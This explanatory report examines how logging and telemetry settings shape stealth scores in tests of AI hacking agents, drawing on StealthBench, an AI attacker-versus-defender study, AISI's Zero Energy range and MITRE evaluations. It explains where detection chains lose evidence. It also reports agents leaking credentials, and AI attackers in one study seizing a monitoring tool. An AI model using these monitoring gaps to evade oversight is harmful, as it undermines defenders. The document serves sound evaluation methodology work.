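# Disclosing and Varying Logging Configuration in Tests of AI Intrusion Stealth

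## How logging settings affect whether an intrusion is detected

Some evaluations of AI hacking agents measure stealth as well as success. Evaluators put the agent in a cyber range, an isolated simulated network for attack and defence tests, and give it a goal, such as reaching a particular server. They then measure how much of its activity the network's monitoring detected. The agent gets a higher stealth score when less of its activity is detected.

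A stealth score depends on both the agent and the network's logging settings. A computer records only some kinds of event, and monitoring software cannot raise an alert about an event that left no record. Two teams could run the same agent through the same attack and publish different stealth scores because one team had turned on more logging. A reader who does not know the settings cannot tell how much of a high score is due to the agent.

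Telemetry means the records of activity that computers, networks and security products produce and send for analysis. A sensor is software or a device that produces telemetry. The telemetry configuration is the full set of settings that determine which events the sensors record, filter, forward and keep.

JeNaye (2021), in *Quality Over Quantity*, points out that limited resources typically prevent a network from recording everything, so a security architect has to decide what to collect and what to ignore. On Linux, rules that record system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) slow the machine, and the manual page *audit.rules(7)* advises administrators to use them only when they have to. Turner, in *Command line process auditing*, an article for Windows administrators, warns that recorded commands can contain passwords, which anyone with access to the log can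 then read. Whoever builds a test network therefore has to choose a logging configuration, and none is obviously correct.

### From an attacker's action to a defender's response

Suppose an agent has gained access to a Windows machine and runs a script in PowerShell, the scripting language and command-line tool that comes with Windows. In the attack data behind the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top 15 Techniques*, running commands through an interpreter was the most common technique, and the vast majority of those cases used PowerShell. Several steps must succeed before a defender responds to the script.

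Defenders can detect an action only if a sensor records it. When a PowerShell script runs, Windows can log the start of the PowerShell process (event 4688), details of the commands that ran (4103) and the text of the script (4104), each controlled by a separate setting. If an administrator has turned on none of these settings, the script may leave nothing in those logs.

Filters then remove some records. Administrators write rules to drop routine events, and some security products also discard part of their own data. Prinos and Brush (2026) encountered this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* when they tested Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. EDR software runs on each machine, records activity, raises alerts and may block actions. For one family of Defender's rules, the central event table shows each unique process only once an hour, with the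 time of its first appearance. A process that triggers such a rule ten times within an hour can therefore look like a single event.

The surviving records must reach the system where defenders analyse them, often a SIEM, which gathers telemetry from many sensors and runs detection rules over it. Prinos and Brush found that some events appeared in a machine's local log but did not reliably reach Defender's central search service, so they also collected logs from each machine directly. Records that arrive can still cause problems for the scripts that process them. Sysmon, an additional logging tool that Microsoft now builds into Windows, displays its messages in the machine's language, and Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* cautions that scripts which read the message text may need changes on non-English systems.

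Next, a detection rule (logic that turns telemetry into an alert) has to match. Some rules need particular records. Splunk, a SIEM maker, says in its guide *Configure Windows event logging to ensure the proper events are logged* that its behavioural detections need events 4688, 4103 and 4104 to flag anomalies.

Even with all three events available, an alert is not certain. Benign programs use PowerShell regularly, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense considers such activity easy to monitor but hard to identify as malicious. Microsoft's *Audit policy recommendations* suggest alerting on an event that strongly indicates unauthorised activity, or on an unusually high number of events, such as a burst of failed logons. On most networks, a single PowerShell launch would meet neither condition.

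Finally, the security operations centre (SOC), a team of people and sometimes AI agents, has to investigate the alert and respond to it. The number of alerts can overwhelm them. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which SOC analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% related to true attacks.

When a test reports "no alert", the cause could lie at any of these points:

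- The network never recorded the action, or a filter or forwarding fault removed the record before any rule ran on it.
- The record arrived, but it matched no rule.
- A rule matched, but the alert went missing before it reached the evaluators.

An undetected intrusion is little evidence that the agent blended in with ordinary activity unless a record of it reached the detection system and matched no rule. Even then, the lack of a match depends as much on the quality of the rules as on the agent's behaviour.

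Losses do happen late in the chain. Prinos and Brush compared Defender's telemetry with the attacking tool's own log, which showed 15 actions that the EDR appeared to have stopped. Defender's records contained a matching block for only 13 of them. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate a loss rate. The researchers could find the gap only because they had kept a separate record of the attacker's actions.

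### What the main sensors record

The Windows security log records security-related events, and the audit policy is the group of settings that controls which kinds of event are logged. Many of these settings are off by default, and Splunk's *Configuring Windows security audit policies for Enterprise Security visibility* warns that many detections depend on them. An important example is process creation auditing, which Turner lists as "Not configured" by default. Event 4688 therefore does not appear until an administrator enables the setting, as Microsoft recommends.

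Process-creation auditing alone records the name of the program but not the full command that launched it. Recording the command line requires another setting, which is also off by default. Microsoft's *Policy CSP ADMX_AuditSettings* gives the same default for Windows 11. The command line can matter a great deal to a detection rule. In Turner's example, the basic event shows only that the Windows script host started, while the command line shows that it ran a particular kind of script.

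Settings can also fail to take effect. Windows has an older, coarser set of audit settings that can overwrite the detailed ones, and Turner tells administrators to check for this. The settings in force on a machine during a run (the effective configuration) may therefore differ from those the test's designers intended.

*Keeping PowerShell* (NSA, CISA, NZ NCSC and NCSC-UK, 2022), guidance from American, New Zealand and British cybersecurity agencies, describes three forms of PowerShell logging. Script block logging records commands and portions of scripts, module logging records details of how commands executed, and transcription records every input and output. All three are off by default, and the agencies recommend turning them on where feasible.

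PowerShell still logs some scripts by default. *Building a Detection Foundation*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, explains that PowerShell has a built-in list of suspicious keywords and logs any match even if nobody has enabled script block logging. With the setting on, PowerShell records the content of every script block it processes, according to Microsoft's *about_Logging*. "Script logging was off" is therefore an imprecise way for a test report to describe a default machine.

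Sysmon (short for System Monitor) adds more detail. It records the full command line of each new process and of the process that launched it, along with file hashes and the loading of drivers and code libraries. It can optionally record network connections and the program responsible for each. Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 include Sysmon as an optional feature, and Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026) confirms that it is off until someone enables it. Administrators can then load a file of rules that include or exclude events. Readers who are told only that Sysmon was installed therefore can't know what it recorded.

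Linux logging defaults vary between distributions. The main sensor is Linux Audit, which can record access to chosen files, particular system calls and the commands that users run, according to Red Hat's *Auditing the system*. It records these only if its rules specify them. By default, Ubuntu neither installs nor enables the audit daemon, the background program that writes this log, according to *Enable auditing on Ubuntu*, a guide from the security vendor Trellix. The daemon does run by default on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 to 9, according to Trellix's *Enable auditing on Red Hat*.

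A running audit daemon may still record very little. SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 comes with a rule that suppresses system-call auditing and overrides any other system-call rules, according to STIG Viewer's *The SUSE operating system must not disable syscall auditing* (2026), a copy of an entry in a US defence configuration guide. An administrator could add system-call rules to such a machine and get no records from them. The statements about Ubuntu and SUSE come from third parties, so an evaluator should check them on the test machines. Linux also keeps ordinary system logs, and Red Hat's *Risk reduction and recovery operations* lists a dedicated file for authentication messages. A machine without audit rules may therefore record a login but not the commands that followed it.

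EDR products collect their own telemetry, which can fill some of these gaps, but they also have many settings. Prinos and Brush count more than 100 baseline policy settings in Microsoft's endpoint product, Defender, which also runs automation that the vendor controls. In their lab, this automation produced 111 containment events in one baseline test and 991 in another two days later, although the researchers had not changed Defender's policy configuration. Alerts left over from earlier tests may have contributed, since the researchers saw much less of this activity once they began clearing old alerts between runs.

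Network sensors record traffic between machines, and identity records cover logons and credential checks. Windows can produce both kinds of record. It has logged successful and failed logons by default since Windows 10 version 1809, but Microsoft lists credential validation auditing as off by default. Microsoft does not recommend for or against logging connections through the Windows Filtering Platform, the part of Windows that permits or blocks network traffic.

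### A stealth score for individual actions

A simple formula separates the effect of collection from the effect of the detection rules. Let visibility, V, be the share of the attacker's actions that leave at least one usable record. Let R be the share of those visible actions that raise an alert. The action-level stealth score is then:

S = 1 − V × R

V × R is the share of all actions that raised an alert, so S is the share that did not. The formula is plain arithmetic and not an established standard.

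A telemetry profile is a named, fixed telemetry configuration used as one condition in a test. In a hypothetical example, an agent performs the same 20 actions under different profiles.

| Profile | Actions recorded | Actions with an alert | V | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8 of 20 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.85 |
| Richer | 16 of 20 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.70 |
| Richer, but no rules match the added records | 16 of 20 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.1875 | 0.85 |

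The agent behaved the same way under the sparse and richer profiles, and the rules caught the same share of the logged actions. S fell from 0.85 to 0.70 because the network collected more records. More logging does not always lower the score, as the last row shows. If nobody has written rules for the added records, R falls as V rises and S stays the same. Evaluators could compare a graded series of profiles to see how far the score moves.

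V also limits how many actions any set of rules could have detected. Under the sparse profile, 12 of the 20 actions left no record, so S cannot fall below 0.60 even if the rules alert on every recorded action. Under the richer profile, the minimum is 0.20. Reporting only the sparse profile's score of 0.85 would not show that, of the 17 actions that raised no alert, the network never recorded 12 and recorded the other 5 without triggering an alert.

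To calculate R, evaluators have to trace each alert to the action that caused it, which is difficult. In the tests by Prinos and Brush, a Defender rule against credential theft fired 55 times while the attacking tool made 370 attempts to extract credentials. As far as the hourly records could show, most of those 55 events came from ordinary Windows activity, so the true detection rate was lower than the 15% obtained by dividing 55 by 370.

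### Individual actions and whole runs

A test can also report the undetected-run rate, which is the share of runs in which no alert met the test's stated definition of detection. Published AI tests define stealth differently, and the choice of definition can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent makes ten runs of 20 actions each, and 30 of the 200 actions raise an alert, so S is 0.85. If a single alert counts as detection, the undetected-run rate is zero when three of those alerts fall in each run and 80% when all 30 fall in two runs.

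A change in logging can change one measure a lot and the other very little. If richer telemetry raises the number of alerts per run from three to six, S drops to 0.70 and the undetected-run rate stays at zero. If an agent raises no alerts and the evaluators then log one more kind of event, which exposes a single action in each run, S falls only from 1.00 to 0.95, but the undetected-run rate falls from 100% to zero.

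Evaluators have to count both the share of actions that raise an alert and the share of runs that raise none, because the second cannot be reliably calculated from the first. The calculation assumes that actions are independent, but similar actions meet the same sensors and the same rules. If every action had an independent 15% chance of raising an alert, an agent would get through 20 actions without any alert in about 4% of runs (0.85 to the power of 20). With a 30% chance, the figure would be about 0.08%. The share of undetected runs also depends on how the test defines detection. A test that requires a SOC analyst to open an investigation will usually report more undetected runs than one that accepts any alert.

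### Detection and prevention

Detection means the monitoring raised an alert about an action, and prevention means a security control stopped it. Many sensors cannot stop an action. Microsoft describes Sysmon as a source of raw telemetry, not active prevention. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 explains that Linux Audit adds no security by itself but helps discover violations.

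EDR products can both detect and block attacks, and their settings determine which they do. Prinos and Brush could set several of Defender's policies to block an action, log it without blocking, or do nothing, whereas the Windows audit policy had no blocking option. They reported detection and prevention separately. In their baseline tests, between 95.7% and 100% of attack events had some matching EDR detection, but the product prevented at most 3.2%. The researchers matched events by machine and time, so some of those detections may have had another cause. Even so, a report that counted unblocked events as undetected would have described the attacker as almost perfectly stealthy.

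Prevention also changes the run that evaluators are scoring. In early trials by Prinos and Brush, Defender's automated response isolated machines and stopped the attacking tool's actions before they produced telemetry, and several consecutive tests recorded almost nothing. An agent that the EDR cuts off after five actions has fewer chances to raise an alert than one that completes all 20. The two agents' stealth scores are not comparable unless the evaluators report whether blocking was on and how far each run got.

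## What published AI intrusion tests say about stealth and logging

Evaluators of AI hacking agents do not agree on what stealth is. Some ask language models to grade the agent's behaviour from a transcript. Others time how long a defender takes to react, and some of the best-known tests record only whether the agent reached its goal. A change in logging can alter some of these results but not others, so a reader needs to know what the evaluators measured before asking which sensors they ran.

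### Grading stealth from a transcript

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) is a benchmark built from 11 incidents in which AI agents found real vulnerabilities but behaved carelessly. The incidents came from bug-bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their systems. In one case, an agent found a working access key and then included it in a file upload, which leaked the key into the target's server logs.

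The benchmark has 14 tasks modelled on such failures. Each pairs a vulnerable web application with a separate container (an isolated software environment) from which the agent attacks it. The agent solves the task by obtaining a hidden string. It can do so carefully or carelessly, and its instructions neither encourage nor discourage stealth.

After each run, three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) judge the transcript. Each judge reads the full transcript, including every command and its output, and a rubric for that task. It decides whether the agent failed on stealth and gives a score between 0 and 1. The majority verdict is final, and an unreadable answer from a judge counts as a failure.

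The rubrics draw on six kinds of mistake:

- leaking credentials
- destructive operations
- setting off the target's defences
- leaving identifying marks in the target's records
- mixing internal notes into reports
- making unnecessary requests

Several of these are failures of professional conduct whether or not anyone detects them. For example, deleting a customer's data to prove a point would be a serious mistake even on a network with no monitoring.

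The main result is the safe success rate, the share of valid runs in which the agent both solved the task and passed on stealth. Dawson and Wood planned 560 runs, with eight models attempting each task five times, but added runs after technical errors and scored 771 in total. Agents solved the task in 527 of these runs, passing on stealth in 338 and failing in 189. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest safe success rate, 53.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Trinity Large Thinking shared the lowest, 34.8%.

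A low safe success rate can reflect weak hacking as well as poor stealth. Trinity solved only 47 of its 115 runs, but about 40 of those solutions passed. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95 of 117, and about 63 of those passed. Trinity's solutions therefore passed more often (85% against 66%), although it finished joint last in the main ranking. Because unsolved runs also lower the rate, the 54% maximum does not mean that every model gave itself away in almost half its runs.

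The uneven number of runs also affects the figures. Dawson and Wood argue that it does not bias the comparison, because each rate is a share of the model's own runs, but the extra runs were not spread evenly across tasks. Kimi K3 has ten runs of a task that every model passed every time, and only one run of a task that no model ever passed. If each task counts equally, Claude Opus 4.8 still leads, but the published per-task figures give it about 45%, down from 53.8%, and Kimi K3 about 44%, down from 52.5%.

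### Why a transcript score does not depend on sensors

The StealthBench judges receive the transcript and the rubric, but not the target's logs or any alerts. Turning every available log in the target's container on or off would not change the score, because the agent would normally see the same responses and the judges would read the same transcript.

An attacker can't see most alerts, so they don't appear in the transcript. The judges can see a defence react only when the reaction reaches the agent, such as when a server starts refusing its requests. The rubric item on setting off defences mentions SIEM alerts, but a judge has to guess whether the agent's behaviour would have caused one.

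That guess can be wrong in either direction. In one StealthBench run, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the task safely and then sent a request that could change an existing project. The judges failed the run. A detection rule might not have distinguished the extra request from ordinary use of the application. An agent that stays within the rubric could also trigger a rule that detects the exploit itself.

Readers therefore cannot convert a safe success rate into an action-level stealth score or an undetected-run rate. However, two laboratories can compare transcript scores without matching their audit policies, provided they use the same tasks, judges and rubrics. Dawson and Wood have published the test software, all 14 tasks, the transcripts and the judges' verdicts. Another team could add sensors to the same tasks and count alerts, which would show how well the judges' verdicts predict detection.

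The judges' accuracy is uncertain. Pairs of judges gave the same pass or fail verdict in 89.9% to 93.9% of runs, but they could have made the same mistakes. Dawson and Wood leave validation by human experts to future work. The three judges were also among the eight models tested, and finished second, third and joint last. Those rankings show no obvious favouritism but don't rule it out.

PentestJudge (2025), an earlier system, also uses a language model to grade the recorded actions of a penetration-testing agent. It splits each assessment into yes-or-no criteria and compares the model's answers with those of human experts. This comparison provides some evidence of the judge's accuracy, which StealthBench lacks. It doesn't provide evidence about detection, because experts reading the agent's actions cannot see which actions a sensor would have recorded.

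The test software may affect behaviour too. StealthBench stops any command after 30 seconds, but some of its rate limits require a 60-second wait. Dawson and Wood list this mismatch as a possible explanation for unsafe behaviour. They also left out Claude Opus 5, which refused to take part, so the results cover only models willing to attempt the tasks.

Some tests measure evasion alongside other skills. The AI security company Irregular has a set of short exercises covering network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of the 22 exercises at least once. This total does not show how many of the evasion exercises the model solved, how reliably it could solve them, or how it would fare against different sensors.

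### Timing an AI defender

A test can include a defender who reads the telemetry and acts on it. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two cyber ranges, one modelled on an enterprise and the other on military infrastructure. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. A company called CYBER RANGES supplied the ranges.

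The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups that analysts link to governments. The defender was either the same model or Alias Robotics' alias2-mini. Five groups, two ranges and two defenders make 20 combinations. The study had 20 experiments, so each combination ran only once, and the results cannot show how much outcomes would vary if the researchers repeated a run.

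Both ranges had Wazuh (a SIEM), Velociraptor (a tool for monitoring and managing endpoints) and Elasticsearch (a database for searching records). The defender usually worked from the SIEM server and could read logs from across the network. It started 30 minutes before the attacker and used the time to change passwords, add firewall rules and review how services were set up. It then watched alerts, logins and network traffic. When it detected an attack, it could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each session lasted about six hours in total.

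Balassone and colleagues measured stealth by the behaviour that gave the attacker away and by the time to detection, which they define as the delay before the attacker's actions trigger a response. That delay therefore depends on the telemetry configuration, the detection rules and the defender, who may see an alert and misjudge it.

If evaluators rerun the test with more logging, the time to detection may fall because the defender has better evidence, or rise because it has more alerts to read. To measure the effect of logging alone, they would need to keep the defending model and its instructions the same. They would also need to say how they treat runs with no detection, because an average over only the detected runs would leave out the stealthiest ones.

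The study's main results concern compromise. The attackers won all ten enterprise experiments, taking over between 2 and 12 machines in each. In all ten military experiments, the defender held the attacker off or the two reached a stalemate. This pattern held across all imitated groups and defending models. An experiment counted as a compromise if the attacker gained control at the Windows domain level or spread to at least three machines. An attacker could meet that condition despite being detected early, or fail to meet it without ever being detected.

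The military results may provide little evidence about the defenders. In earlier work that Balassone and colleagues cite, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range of this kind, compared with 4 hours for an enterprise range. The attacker in the new study had about five and a half hours, so a reader would expect it to fail on the military range even with no defender. The researchers respond that longer sessions would not have changed the outcomes, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating their scans. Undefended runs of the same length would help to show whether the defenders made a difference. In the team's earlier experiments, AI defenders had reduced attackers' success rates by between 0% and 55%.

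In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor and used it to control machines. An evaluator measuring stealth cannot simply trust data from a monitoring tool that the attacker controls, although the takeovers do not prove that an attacker altered any records. The evaluator could check for alterations by keeping a separate copy of the telemetry where neither agent can reach it.

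The defender had a head start and could change firewall rules and services before the attack began. Two runs that started from identical machines might therefore have had different effective configurations when the attacker arrived. Settings saved at the start of the session would not show those changes.

### Tests that measured compromise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run some of the most widely reported intrusion tests. These tests measure whether a model can take over a network, and AISI openly states what they leave out.

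In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. The test therefore produced no stealth result. Even with sensors added, an alert count would have measured the behavior of an agent that had no reason to avoid detection.

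AISI then built harder ranges. Its technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, which tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through an enterprise network where the designers planted none. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

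Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate Windows environments for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection. The model starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login details for the company's Windows domains. It has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the research domain's main administrator account. AISI gave the models only this objective.

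The two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
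| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for these tests, and it cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on.

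The endpoint protection did not stop the Astra models from reaching the goal in the 23 successes, but it may still have detected their activity. An EDR product can detect far more than it blocks, as Prinos and Brush found with Defender. Each Zero Energy success could have triggered hundreds of alerts or none.

The range had no security operations centre and no incident response by people or AI, so an alert could affect the outcome only if the endpoint software acted on it automatically. In remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

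Haigh also expects attacks of this kind to be detectable, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, though he warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement from the range. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted about 15 hours from the model's first action to its last, and the fastest lasted just over 5 hours. Defenders would have had at most that long to respond, and less if the first alert came late.

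### What Zero Energy's disclosed limits mean for detection

AISI's technical report, as summarised by Help Net Security, disclosed limits that would matter to anyone later measuring stealth on Zero Energy. The machines ran patches from before September 2026. AISI had also turned off several Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. These protections did not work well with nested virtualisation, where one virtual machine runs inside another.

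An evaluator should expect such compromises in a simulated network and report them, as AISI did. Weaker protection can change a stealth score even if logging stays the same. An easier route may take the agent fewer actions, which gives the sensors fewer chances to record something suspicious.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Without users there is little ordinary activity, so an intruder has less to blend in with, but analysts would also face fewer false alarms than in a real company. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Without cloud services, whole categories of telemetry are missing, such as sign-in records from a cloud identity provider. AISI points out that most organisations rely on such providers and on cloud-based security tools.

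The most instructive limit came from a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers. AISI says this put them in a position of "assumed compromise", though still without login details. The models could therefore skip the opening stage of the attack, and any sensors watching that stage would have had less to record. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had not caught the error.

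The network in use differed from the one AISI had designed, even though specialists had helped build and review it. A similar mistake in the logging settings would be harder to spot because it would result in missing records. According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

Press accounts of the technical report mention endpoint protection but do not name the product, its version or its policy, and they do not describe the Windows audit policy. The full technical report may include these details. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the endpoint software was supposed to block the kinds of action the models took. If AISI kept the software's alerts from the 23 successful runs, it could still learn something about stealth by matching them against the models' transcripts and counting the actions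 that raised an alert.

### Logging details that readers can recover

Missing logging details weaken some tests more than others. They do not affect a StealthBench score. For Zero Energy, they matter little to the finding that the models reached their goal, apart from the endpoint software's blocking policy, but they matter a great deal if someone cites that finding as evidence that the models are hard to detect. They weaken the Alias Robotics study most, because its time to detection depends directly on what the defender could see.

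Readers cannot tell what that study logged from the names of its tools, Wazuh and Velociraptor. As with Sysmon, what they record depends on how an administrator sets them up.

The agents' instructions also differed, so these tests would not have measured the same thing even with identical logging. StealthBench's instructions did not mention stealth, and Zero Energy's models received only a goal. The Alias Robotics attackers had to imitate particular groups, one of which the researchers describe as ultra-stealthy.

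The table shows what each test discloses about items that could affect detection. "Not applicable" means the item has no bearing on what the evaluators measured. "Not found" applies only to the named account, either the overview of the Alias Robotics study or press coverage of Zero Energy. The full documents may contain the missing details.

| Evaluation | Sensors | Versions | Audit policy | Detection rules | Forwarding | Response |
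|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthBench | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Rate limits in some tasks |
| PentestJudge | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Alias Robotics study | Wazuh, Velociraptor and Elasticsearch | Not found in overview | Not found in overview | Not found in overview | Central log collection; settings not found in overview | AI defender able to block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services |
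| The Last Ones | No defensive tools | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy | Endpoint protection; product not found in press coverage | Not found in press coverage | Not found in press coverage | Not found in press coverage | Not found in press coverage | Automated endpoint protection; no SOC or incident response |

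## What endpoint security tests disclose about product configuration

Endpoint security vendors have submitted their products to outside testers for years. Those testers face the same problem as AI evaluators, because a detection result depends on the product's configuration. One of the best-known programmes is ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims (tactics) and methods (techniques).

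MITRE lets vendors change their products partway through a test and labels any results that follow a change. AI evaluators could use the same label, although readers learn less from it than they did before 2024.

### How MITRE runs a test

Each round imitates one or more real hacking groups. As Trifiletti describes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, one team studies public intelligence about the groups and writes realistic scenarios. Another builds the tools and develops a complete intrusion into a simulated network. A third examines the traces the intrusion leaves and decides what a product should detect and which data would support the detection.

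Vendors then deploy their products in the test environment. After the attack, the testers process the results and take feedback before publishing, according to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*. (MITRE Engenuity is a subsidiary that ran several of the rounds.)

The testers follow a script divided into steps and sub-steps. The 2020 round had 174 sub-steps, and the 2025 round had 90. Since every vendor faces the same sub-steps, readers can compare the share that each product detected.

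MITRE tests detection separately from prevention. Jiang, who works for CyCraft, a vendor in the 2020 round, explains in *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* that vendors in that round had to turn off blocking or set it to alert only, so that the attack could run to the end. This rule avoids a problem Prinos and Brush had with Defender, whose automated response stopped some attacks before they produced much telemetry.

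A separate, optional test in 2020 measured blocking, and 17 of the 29 vendors took part. Once a product blocked an attack, the testers skipped the sub-steps that followed. A result of "none" in this test meant either that the attack had succeeded or that the product had blocked it without telling the user.

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* states that the programme produces no scores, rankings or ratings. The programme assigns a category to each sub-step, and vendors calculate their own headline percentages from those categories.

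### What the detection categories mean

Products describe suspicious activity in different ways, so MITRE translates their output into common categories, as it explains in a passage quoted by NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company. The definitions of these categories have changed. The table draws on Jiang's account of the 2020 round and on definitions given by two vendors, Cynet for 2023 and Sophos for 2025.

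| Category | 2020 and 2023 rounds | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Detection identifies the attacker's method | Alert identifies the attacker's method |
| Tactic | Detection identifies the attacker's aim | Alert identifies the aim but not the method |
| General | Detection marks the activity as malicious or abnormal, with little context | Alert marks the activity as suspicious but names neither aim nor method |
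| Telemetry | Product shows a record of the activity without marking it as malicious | No longer used |
| None | Product shows no data about the activity | No alert, though the product may have recorded the activity |
| Not applicable | Vendor did not take part in this portion (2020) | Testers did not assess the sub-step, for example because of a technical limitation |

The telemetry category covered records that an analyst could find only by looking for them. The 2018-round entries reproduced on the blog reply-to-all (2019) include a record of a Windows registry tool starting, with its full command line. MITRE classed this as telemetry, and labeled it "tainted" because the product had linked the record to an earlier alert about the process that launched the tool.

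That label matters for AI tests too. An agent's action may raise no alert of its own but still appear on an analyst's screen because the product has connected it to something suspicious. The action-level stealth score depends on whether evaluators count such an action as detected, so they should publish their rule.

In the 2020 round, MITRE Engenuity published two totals that roughly correspond to quantities in the stealth formula. "Visibility" counted the sub-steps with at least telemetry, and its share of all sub-steps resembles V. "Analytic coverage" counted the sub-steps with a general, tactic or technique detection, and its share of all sub-steps resembles V × R. The match is loose because a detection did not have to be an alert. MITRE had dropped its separate label for alerts that year because vendors present them so differently.

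MITRE removed the telemetry category in 2024. WithSecure, a vendor, welcomed the decision because it stopped companies from presenting tens of thousands of raw events as proof that their products worked. Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* similarly explains that recording an attack does not necessarily help anyone detect it. MITRE (2025) went further in the latest published round by rebalancing the detection test to favour alerts with useful context.

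The change makes sense for buyers with too few analysts to search raw records. But it makes the effect of logging harder to study, because "none" now covers both actions the product never recorded and actions it recorded without raising an alert. Readers can still calculate the share of sub-steps that raised no alert, but they cannot tell how much of that share is due to missing records and how much to missing rules.

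### Results after a vendor changes its product

MITRE's detection test lets vendors change their products and retest. In 2024, the detection runs came first, then a day for changes and retests, then the protection test, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. During the retest day, vendors could add detection rules, collect more telemetry or alter the user interface. The day was optional, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*.

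MITRE marks the resulting detections with a modifier called "Configuration Change". In the 2020 round it distinguished three kinds, which Jiang defines as follows:

- **Data source:** the vendor turns on a source of data that was not fully enabled during the first run.
- **Detection logic:** the vendor adds or adjusts a rule or parameter after learning how the attack worked.
- **UX (user experience):** the product had already recorded the activity, and the vendor changes the interface so that the evaluators can see it.

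These changes affect different steps between an action and an alert. A data-source change can raise V, and a new rule can raise R. A UX change can reveal a record of an action that the product seemed to have missed, without changing the stored records or the rules.

In a hypothetical sub-step, the attacker uses a built-in Windows tool to list the members of an administrators' group. The product can record new processes, but the vendor has left that setting off on the server. The testers find no data, so the first result is "none". The vendor then turns the setting on, and the testers repeat the sub-step. The product now shows when the tool started and under which account, but no rule marks this as suspicious.

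| Run | Result under the 2020 rules | Result under the 2025 categories |
|---|---|---|
| First run | None | None |
| Retest with process recording on | Telemetry, Configuration Change (Data Source) | None |

Without the modifier, a reader of the 2020-style result would see only "telemetry" and assume that the product, as first installed, had recorded the action. A customer who left the setting off would get no record of it. The reader would also not learn that the improvement came from one collection setting and not from a better rule.

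If this was one of 20 sub-steps and the product had originally recorded 12 of them, V would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. The stealth score would stay the same, because no new alert appeared. Under the 2025 categories, the published result would not show that anything had changed.

Jiang found that 24 of the 29 vendors made configuration changes in 2020, averaging 28 each and ranging from 4 to 88. Detections that followed a change made up 9% of all detections in the round. Of these, 67.9% reached the technique category and 17.6% were telemetry.

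The 9% shows that settings and rules affected a noticeable share of results even among vendors who had prepared for the test. It does not estimate how much logging affects detection in general, because vendors chose what to retest after seeing the attack and had little reason to retest sub-steps where they had already done well. The 17.6% is not the share of changes that involved data sources, since turning on a new source can also lead to a full technique detection.

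Timing also affected the 2020 results. Jiang reports that 21 vendors had at least one delayed detection, which was not immediately available to the evaluators. An AI test that stops counting alerts when the agent finishes could miss delayed detections, so its report should include how long the evaluators waited.

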